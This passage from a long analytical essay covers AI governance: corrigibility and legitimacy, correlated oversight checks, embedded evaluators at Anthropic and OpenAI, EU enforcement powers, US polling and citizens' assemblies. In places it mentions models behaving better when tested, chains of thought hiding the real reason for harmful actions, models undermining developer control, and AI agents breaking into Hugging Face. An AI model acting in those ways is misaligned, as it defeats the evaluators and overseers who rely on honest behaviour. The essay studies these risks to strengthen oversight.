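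| Institutional resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure; design may fix it |

He calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and would persist no matter how engineers built the system. Four of the six dimensions fail in this way.

The Roman dictatorship shows why corrigibility is hard. In an emergency the Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. A superintelligent system that could escape human control would have to accept that control willingly, or engineers would have to build constraints that hold however clever it is. Rost finds no method shown to work at that level, but still classes the failure as contingent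 because technical progress might remove it.

### Hidden reasoning and reasoning nobody could follow

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The developer withheld the method as a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not allow a score to determine a sentence.

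COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, so experts could have followed its reasoning if the company had disclosed it. Rost calls this kind of hidden reasoning "opacity", and disclosure or better tools for studying AI systems might fix it. Incomprehensibility is worse because people would have full access to the reasoning and still be unable to follow it. A 200-page court judgment is hard to read, but a patient reader can follow it because the judge thinks in much the same way.

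The philosopher John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons accessible to all citizens. The distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility matters because opacity makes such justification difficult for now, while incomprehensibility might make it impossible.

Rost thinks we should expect a superintelligent authority to be incomprehensible. If its advantage comes from thinking in ways people cannot, it would lose that advantage by restricting itself to arguments they can follow. This reasoning seems to overlook that finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks, as mathematical proofs show. An AI system might find a good tax policy through a search nobody could follow and then give a plain argument for it. Citizens could judge the argument on its merits, though they might not know whether it was the system's real reason.

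Software can check a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read. This works only where people can state exactly what counts as correct, which they seldom can in politics. Still, such cases suggest that a large gap in ability does not always rule out justification. Rost accepts that his classification is open to debate. If the problem were only opacity, the failure of legitimacy would not be structural.

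### What design can fix

Rost thinks better institutional design might deal with the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. Subsidiarity is hard to maintain because a successful AI authority would tend to gain power. Legislatures impressed by its work might give it more policy areas, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because the intervention worked. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague, so a system responsible for trade treaties could find good reasons to get involved in labour law. He suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis rules written in advance, and independent bodies to settle boundary disputes.

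A procedure for raising objections may not be enough for effective oversight. National parliaments in the EU can object that a proposed law belongs at the national level, and if enough of them do, the European Commission must review the proposal. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of support among governments, and it could have gone ahead despite the parliaments' objections.

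A single authority is not resilient, because if it fails, the whole system fails. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another. That would help if they made different mistakes, but systems built by similar methods from similar data might make the same ones.

Rost thinks the other two structural failures, of legitimacy and non-domination, need new political theory. Power is a separate problem from reasons that nobody can follow. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as someone's uncontrolled capacity to interfere in other people's lives, even if they never use it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, for instance by replacing its officials or narrowing their mandate. But if a system dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are, replacing officials won't help. Rost argues that existing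 theory does not even explain what it would mean to contest such a system's decisions.

His distinction between bounded and radical gaps has a problem. He counts a gap as radical once it stops the usual mechanisms from working, so it is nearly true by definition that they fail. He answers a related charge of circularity by pointing out that the framework gives mixed verdicts on existing institutions. This fairly answers the charge that he rigged the test, but it does not show that the gap is radical for any particular AI system, which a regulator would still have to establish one task at a time.

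### From an AI ruler to an AI product

Most AI regulation concerns commercial systems, which have no constitutional authority. A chatbot cannot fine or imprison anyone, so its developer does not owe citizens a justification for each answer. The agent a regulator has to control is the company, whose human managers can testify, pay fines and go to prison.

Voters oversee legislators, who oversee an agency, which oversees the company, which oversees the AI system. Ordinary tools for controlling agents work as far down as the company, but the gap in ability remains between the company and the system. If the company's engineers cannot judge what the system is doing, an honest executive can tell a committee only what she believes. Threatening her with prison might make her more careful, but it cannot give her knowledge that the company doesn't have.

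Corrigibility applies to products almost unchanged, since somebody must be able to stop a system that is doing harm. Resilience also matters if thousands of businesses depend on the same few models. Legitimacy and non-domination become pressing again when a government uses an AI system to decide individual cases, such as benefit claims. Rost adds that the distinction between hidden and incomprehensible reasoning already applies to language models, because regulators can inspect their outputs but cannot fully trace how the models produced them.

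### Checks that fail together

Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to understand the agent. They must be able to follow its reasoning to accept it, evaluate its work to hold it to account, and understand its decisions to contest them. If the gap between the agent's abilities and theirs becomes radical, he argues, they lose all three checks at once.

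Some illustrative numbers, which are not estimates for any real system, show how much this matters. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability

$$0.2\times0.2\times0.2=0.008$$

or 0.8 per cent. If all three rely on one ability, and that ability fails 20 per cent of the time, they all miss the fault 20 per cent of the time. The public would be 25 times as likely to face an undetected fault, even though each check on its own looked exactly as reliable as before.

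Real checks would probably fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the probability that the shared ability fails, so that every check misses the fault, and let $q$ be the probability that any one check misses it when the shared ability works. Then

$$P(\text{all three miss})=c+(1-c)q^3$$

Suppose a shared cause makes all three checks miss a fault with a probability $c$ of 5 per cent. For each check to keep its overall miss rate of 20 per cent, its chance of missing the fault when the shared cause is absent, $q$, must be about 15.8 per cent. All three then miss the fault about 5.4 per cent of the time, which is nearly seven times as often as independent checks would, even though the shared cause accounts for only a quarter of each check's misses. A fourth or fifth check would help very little, because the combined miss rate can never fall below 5 per cent.

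An AI product might go through the developer's own tests, an outside evaluation and a government review. All three might rely on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. If that text left out the real reason for a harmful action, all three could miss it.

Some checks don't need this ability, though. An inspector can test whether an off switch works without following a model's reasoning, and a hospital can count injured patients without knowing why a system gave bad advice. Rost's argument therefore supports using checks that depend on different things, and it is weaker where existing checks already do.

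### Governing without understanding

One reply to Rost goes further, arguing that overseers need not understand an AI system at all if they can make its developer responsible for it.

Institutions could place the burden of proof on developers. Drug agencies sometimes approve medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because the manufacturer has shown in trials that patients do better. If the evidence is too weak, the medicine stays off the market. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could not sell a system if nobody knew whether it was safe.

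Somebody would still have to judge the evidence. Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. A regulator who could not rule this out might refuse every advanced system. Overseers can refuse a system without understanding it, so they would keep some control even if the gap were radical. But they would also lose whatever good those systems might do, and the pressure to approve them would grow as they became more capable.

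Liability requires even less understanding in advance, because a court can start from the harm. It also puts pressure on the company, which is usually in the best position to prevent harm. But the condition $pS>g$ still applies. A victim has to notice the harm and trace it to the system, and the company has to be able to pay. If a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, the threat of damages cannot make its owners take the full cost into account. Liability therefore suits frequent, visible harms better than a rare catastrophe or slow harm that nobody recognises.

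Legislators can also restrict how AI is used, for example by barring AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons or requiring a doctor to sign every prescription. Inspectors can often check whether a company has obeyed such a rule. But the doctor's signature adds little protection if the doctor can no longer tell when the system is wrong. Such limits also tend to loosen for the reasons Rost gives about AI authorities, since each success is an argument for allowing the next use. And a company may use its strongest models internally, where outsiders cannot see whether it is following the rules.

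These measures reduce how much overseers have to understand, but most of them still require someone to find out what is happening inside the company, which is the argument for having independent evaluators.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains that this is too late because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before then, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo argues that the problem behind the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose much earlier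 in development, so final tests could not have caught it.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and asked other companies to do the same. Altman soon made a similar promise. But in October *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication of the results because they worried about trade secrets.

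Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive such access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, since some information would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and tell the public what they concluded.

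Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Anthropic gives six independent researchers from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

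These terms are much better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and the researchers did not change their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's internal report.

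In its first major study from inside Anthropic, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

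METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk, so readers could not check most of that evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this study, although in October it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. The work began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

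The stay did bring out information that the public would not otherwise have had. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a true figure that was plausibly higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

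METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Embedded evaluators can therefore narrow the gap between what a company knows and what it tells people, but they cannot close it for readers who must take the missing evidence on trust.

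### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They work under different terms, all narrower than Altman's promise suggested. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's description of what assessors may see: unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

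METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The agreement lets Apollo explain its working conditions publicly. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish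 it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the restrictions. The non-profit has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can read raw chains of thought and use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

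OpenAI can ask for non-public information to be removed from Transluce's report, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, so people with authority over the company will see it. But the public will learn nothing from this assessment about unreleased models, which may be the most capable ones and which Apollo considers a source of some of the most severe risks.

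Critics also complained about access to people. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is awkward for someone who wants to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

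Evaluators are themselves agents of the public, so the principal–agent problem applies to them too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and lacks authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed the ties, and its later disagreement with Anthropic suggests that they did not stop it from criticising the company. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order it to change. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

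Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This is a voluntary version of the burden of proof. To make it binding, some authority would have to stop development when a claim failed.

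### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has some of that authority. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

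Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

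Transluce can only report that OpenAI refused it access, whereas the Commission can fine a company for refusing. The Commission doesn't need to understand a model to impose that fine, since a missing document is easy to recognise. The size of the fine may matter less than the chance of detection. For illustration, if a company gained 1 per cent of its turnover by breaking a rule and kept the gain, the maximum fine would make the violation unprofitable only when the chance of detection was above one in three. The threat of losing the European market could deter the company more than the fine.

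The Act lets a developer sell a model without first proving to the Commission that it is safe. To restrict the model, officials have to find the evidence and judge it, with help from experts if they need it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers experiments inside AI companies, which would leave the Commission with little power over a dangerous model until the company was ready to sell it.

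## What the public thinks about advanced AI

Legislators decide what powers a regulator gets, and they care what voters want. Surveys since 2023 show fairly clearly that most Americans are worried about AI. It is much harder to tell how carefully they have thought about their answers, or whether these views affect how anyone votes.

In 2023, 40 per cent of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good. The share fell to 31 per cent in 2025 and rose to 39 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Pew's figures changed even less. In August 2023, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Three years later the share was about half, though young adults had become more worried (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The lack of change is surprising, given how much AI systems improved in those three years.

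### The polls of 2026

By September 2026, the pace of AI development was a campaign issue. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, President Trump had refused, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and Democrats were attacking Trump for refusing. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year, all with margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 points.

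| Pollster | Dates (2026) | People asked | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What AI companies should do, with options to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | 5% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | 1% |
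| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in America is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% | 8% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly, too slowly" or about right | 59% | 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | 7% |

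Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Eighty-six per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Only 24 per cent had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

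A poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave that much importance to competing with China, Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

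Fewer pollsters have asked about superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked 1,000 registered voters about it, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

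In November the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. According to *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The kind of handover to AI that some people in the industry favour would therefore be unpopular even if nothing went wrong.

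Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys in 25 countries, not including China, with about 28,000 respondents outside the United States. A median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 per cent were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent. Because Pew asked about AI in daily life, its figures are at best an indirect guide to what people outside America think about superintelligence.

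### How wording moves the answer

CBS and Quinnipiac put similar questions to American adults about a week apart and found 55 and 77 per cent support, respectively, for slowing AI down. Sampling error cannot explain the 22-point gap. Unlike CBS's question, Quinnipiac's included a reason to slow down, that nobody had yet evaluated the systems' safety, and made the delay sound temporary.

The share who would stop AI altogether varies much more. It was 12 per cent in CBS's poll and 30 per cent in Quinnipiac's, and both let people choose "slow down" instead. When Blue Rose asked people whether they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, 58 per cent said they would. Some of the difference may come from timing or how each firm finds its respondents, but many people who want AI to slow down would probably press a stop button if the only alternative were to leave things as they are.

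Pollsters also change the result by letting people say they don't know. In early May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow, which left nobody undecided. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question and got 65, 22 and 1 per cent, so about 12 per cent had no opinion. Opinion had probably not softened, despite the six-point drop in the share answering "too fast", because that share was 74 per cent (65 out of 88) among people who gave an opinion in the second poll.

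Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose that answer in 2026. Quinnipiac asks only whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and more than half choose harm.

Question wording affects poll results most on extinction. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" that an AI system "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely, much as people worry about plane crashes. YouGov's second poll in May asked whether people agreed with a claim adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, that a superintelligence would kill every human being, whoever built it. 22 per cent agreed and 50 per cent disagreed. Respondents tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, and majorities in the same poll agreed with remarks by the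 pope, Google's chief executive and Altman, so the 22 per cent may overstate how many people believe the claim. Most Americans seem to regard extinction as a possibility worth guarding against, but few expect it.

### Opinions on things people have hardly considered

In the 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans several times over four years. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, found that on a typical policy question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. Suppose a share $s$ of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random each time. Then

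$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}=0.65$$

so $s$ is 0.3. On this crude model, only three people in ten had an opinion at all.

People will also answer questions about things that do not exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion.

Random answering cannot explain a poll result as lopsided as 86 to 9 per cent in favour of independent safety standards for AI. People who answer at random split evenly between the options, so if 9 per cent were opposed, at most 18 per cent of the sample can have been guessing.

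John Zaller's account fits these results better. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that most people hold many partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A question that mentions safety makes people think about safety. On this view, the answers are sincere and reflect a real leaning, but a different question or a month of different news could change them.

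The public's views on AI are mixed but not contradictory, and a poll that asks about only one of them will give a misleading picture. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, but slightly more people were optimistic about its future (44 per cent) than pessimistic (41 per cent). In YouGov's second May poll, 65 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, and the same share agreed that it would open up new ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27 per cent of Americans use AI every day, while fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision about a loan, a job or parole without human supervision.

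It is also unclear what people have in mind when they answer. In the same May poll, 43 per cent thought AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, and only 17 per cent thought it was better. Many respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot that makes silly mistakes rather than a system that outperforms experts. Their answers are a reasonable guide to how people feel about the AI they know, but a weaker guide to how they feel about superintelligence. Some people change their minds after a few days of hearing evidence about it.

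### Before and after July 2026

A poll that put an identically worded question to similar samples before and after the July break-in at Hugging Face would help show whether the incident changed people's minds.

Quinnipiac University's question about day-to-day life meets that standard. In March, 55 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September, 53 per cent did, a change well within the margin of error. But an attack on a company most people have never heard of has little to do with their daily lives, so this is a poor question for detecting its effect.

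The Economist/YouGov question about pace is more relevant, and its wording appears to have stayed the same from late May to October.

| Poll | People asked | Too quickly | About right | Too slowly | "Too quickly" among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–1 June | Adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | Adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 71% |
| 2–5 October | Registered voters | 71% | 21% | 1% | 76% |

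The figure had not risen by July, but YouGov conducted that poll about a month before OpenAI published its official report on the breach, and many respondents may not have heard of the breach. By October the figure was eight points higher than in July, a rise that chance would not easily produce, but YouGov was by then reporting on registered voters, who were less often undecided. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the rise was about five points since July and about two since May.

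Even a real increase would be hard to attribute to the breach, because between July and October Anthropic and Meta had incidents of their own, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump made the subject partisan. A better comparison may come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). It put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, so a third round would have a proper baseline.

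The gap between the parties changed much more than the overall figure. At the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October it was 82 and 59 per cent, which widened the gap from five points to 23. The change of sample may account for some of this, but other questions show a similar split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. People often follow party leaders on subjects they have not thought much about, and in September the leaders began to disagree loudly. If that is the explanation, AI could become an issue like climate change, where a large majority favours action and one party mostly opposes it.

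### Why concern does not turn into votes

*The American Voter* (1960), by Angus Campbell and colleagues, argues that an issue can affect someone's vote only if they have an opinion on it, care about it enough, and think one party is closer to their opinion than the other.

Most Americans have an opinion about the pace of AI, but few care about it as much as other issues. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about. Half of them said AI was moving too fast. The poll was for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician and advocate of AI regulation whom the industry had campaigned against. Bores had reason to hope for a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. A month later Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*,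 found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

Voters also saw little difference between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Voters who trust neither party have no way to express their concern at a general election.

Some people may also care less because they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, even though just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe.

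A politician might ignore a large majority if people in the minority are more likely to switch their votes over the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast and 27 per cent thought the pace was about right. Suppose 2 per cent of the first group would switch their vote over AI, and 5 per cent of the second group would, perhaps because they work in the industry. Out of every 100 voters, about 1.3 in the majority and 1.4 in the minority would then switch, so a candidate would gain nothing by siding with the majority.

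Political scientists often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Christopher Wlezien (2005), in *On the salience of political issues*, pointed out that the answers reflect both how important an issue is and how badly things are going. A voter may think superintelligence matters more than anything else this century and still answer "prices", because prices are hurting her now. The answers therefore probably understate concern about future dangers, and are a better guide to what politicians feel pressed to do this year.

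Worries about jobs could change public opinion on AI faster than worries about extinction. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of U.S. workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, seven percentage points more than a year earlier.

### The data-centre ballots

In November 2026 some Americans voted on local ballot measures about data centres, an issue connected with AI. Fortune reports that data centres had also become prominent in major political races before the midterms.

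A vote against a data centre should not be counted as a vote against superintelligence, because most opponents give local reasons. When Quinnipiac asked in March about an AI data centre in people's own community, 65 per cent were opposed, and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent water use. In YouGov's second May poll, 60 per cent opposed data centres in their own community, but only 48 per cent thought new ones were bad for the country. At least 12 per cent therefore objected to having one nearby without thinking new ones were bad for the country.

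The towns that voted on data centres are not representative of the country, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where a company wants to build or neighbours have already organised. Rejecting a data centre also does little to slow AI if the company can build it in the next county.

Still, the ballots met all the conditions that a general election fails to meet. The burdens were local, voters knew which side they were on, and they could vote on the issue directly. A voter who wants AI companies to slow down has no direct way to vote for that.

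### Are these majorities a mandate?

The direction of the answers hardly depends on the wording. In all five polls on the pace of AI development, most people wanted it to slow down or thought it was going too fast, and no more than 8 per cent wanted it to go faster. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent supported standards "even if it slows down AI development", so the usual complaint that people want safety only when it requires no trade-off does not apply to them. Competition with China does not seem to change many minds either. When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development.

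As Dahl argued about nuclear weapons, deciding how much risk to run does not take technical expertise. Paying little attention to AI is also not the same as consenting to its development. Most voters rarely think about aviation safety, but that does not entitle airlines to set their own standards. AI companies have even less of a mandate to press ahead, since no one voted for that and nearly three-quarters of the public distrust the people in charge.

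The case against is that a preference for going slower is not a policy, because it leaves open how much slower, for how long, who would enforce it and what people would give up. The majority divides over those questions. Support for stopping AI ranges from 12 to 58 per cent, depending on how pollsters ask. In the Fox poll, 28 per cent wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 36 per cent were confident in January 2026 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39 per cent in 2023. Voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November, but AI was so low on their list of priorities that the result is hard to read as an instruction about AI.

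Legislators can fairly claim a public mandate for independent safety standards, because pollsters have asked about almost exactly that policy, with a tradeoff attached, and respondents overwhelmingly supported it. The majority for banning superintelligence is smaller, and most of the people in it have never heard the case for building superintelligence or a serious estimate of what enforcing a ban would take. A poll cannot show whether they would still support a ban if they had.

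## What citizens' panels on AI have done

A mini-public is a small cross-section of the public whose members, unlike poll respondents, spend days considering evidence and arguments before giving their views. Since 2023, a university, an American county and several AI companies have run exercises of this kind on AI, although participants in some of them deliberated little.

### How a lottery becomes a panel

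The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technology institute in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes how the organisers chose the members. Switzerland's statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random from the French-speaking regions. Each person got a letter asking them to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they could spare four days. Of the 734 people who filled it in, 177 were willing and free, or about 2.5 per cent of everyone who got a letter.

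The 177 people who volunteered to spend two weekends discussing AI were more likely than the 734 to have a university-level education (49 per cent against 44) and less likely to place themselves firmly on the political right (7 per cent against 11). A simple lottery among the volunteers would have reproduced that slant, so the organisers gave those from underrepresented groups a better chance of selection.

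If the organizers had wanted half of the 40 seats to go to people without a degree, and only 60 of the 177 volunteers lacked one, each of those 60 would have had a one-in-three chance of a seat and each of the other 117 about a one-in-six chance. A real draw has to balance age, sex, education and politics at once, but works on the same principle.

In the final group of 40, 37.5 per cent had a university-level education and 8 per cent were on the political right. Weighting can correct only for characteristics the questionnaire asked about. If people who think nobody will listen to them throw away their invitation letters, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

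The Swiss panel spent most of its first day and the morning of its second hearing from and questioning experts and two members of parliament. Small groups then wrote down the issues they thought most important, which the organisers sorted into eight clusters. On the third day the panel cut these to five. On the fourth it drafted proposals, argued about them in full session, and voted where it had to choose between them. Staff edited the wording on a large screen while everybody watched.

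No government had commissioned this assembly, so none owed its members the reply that a commissioning government usually has to give, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

### What the Swiss panel wanted

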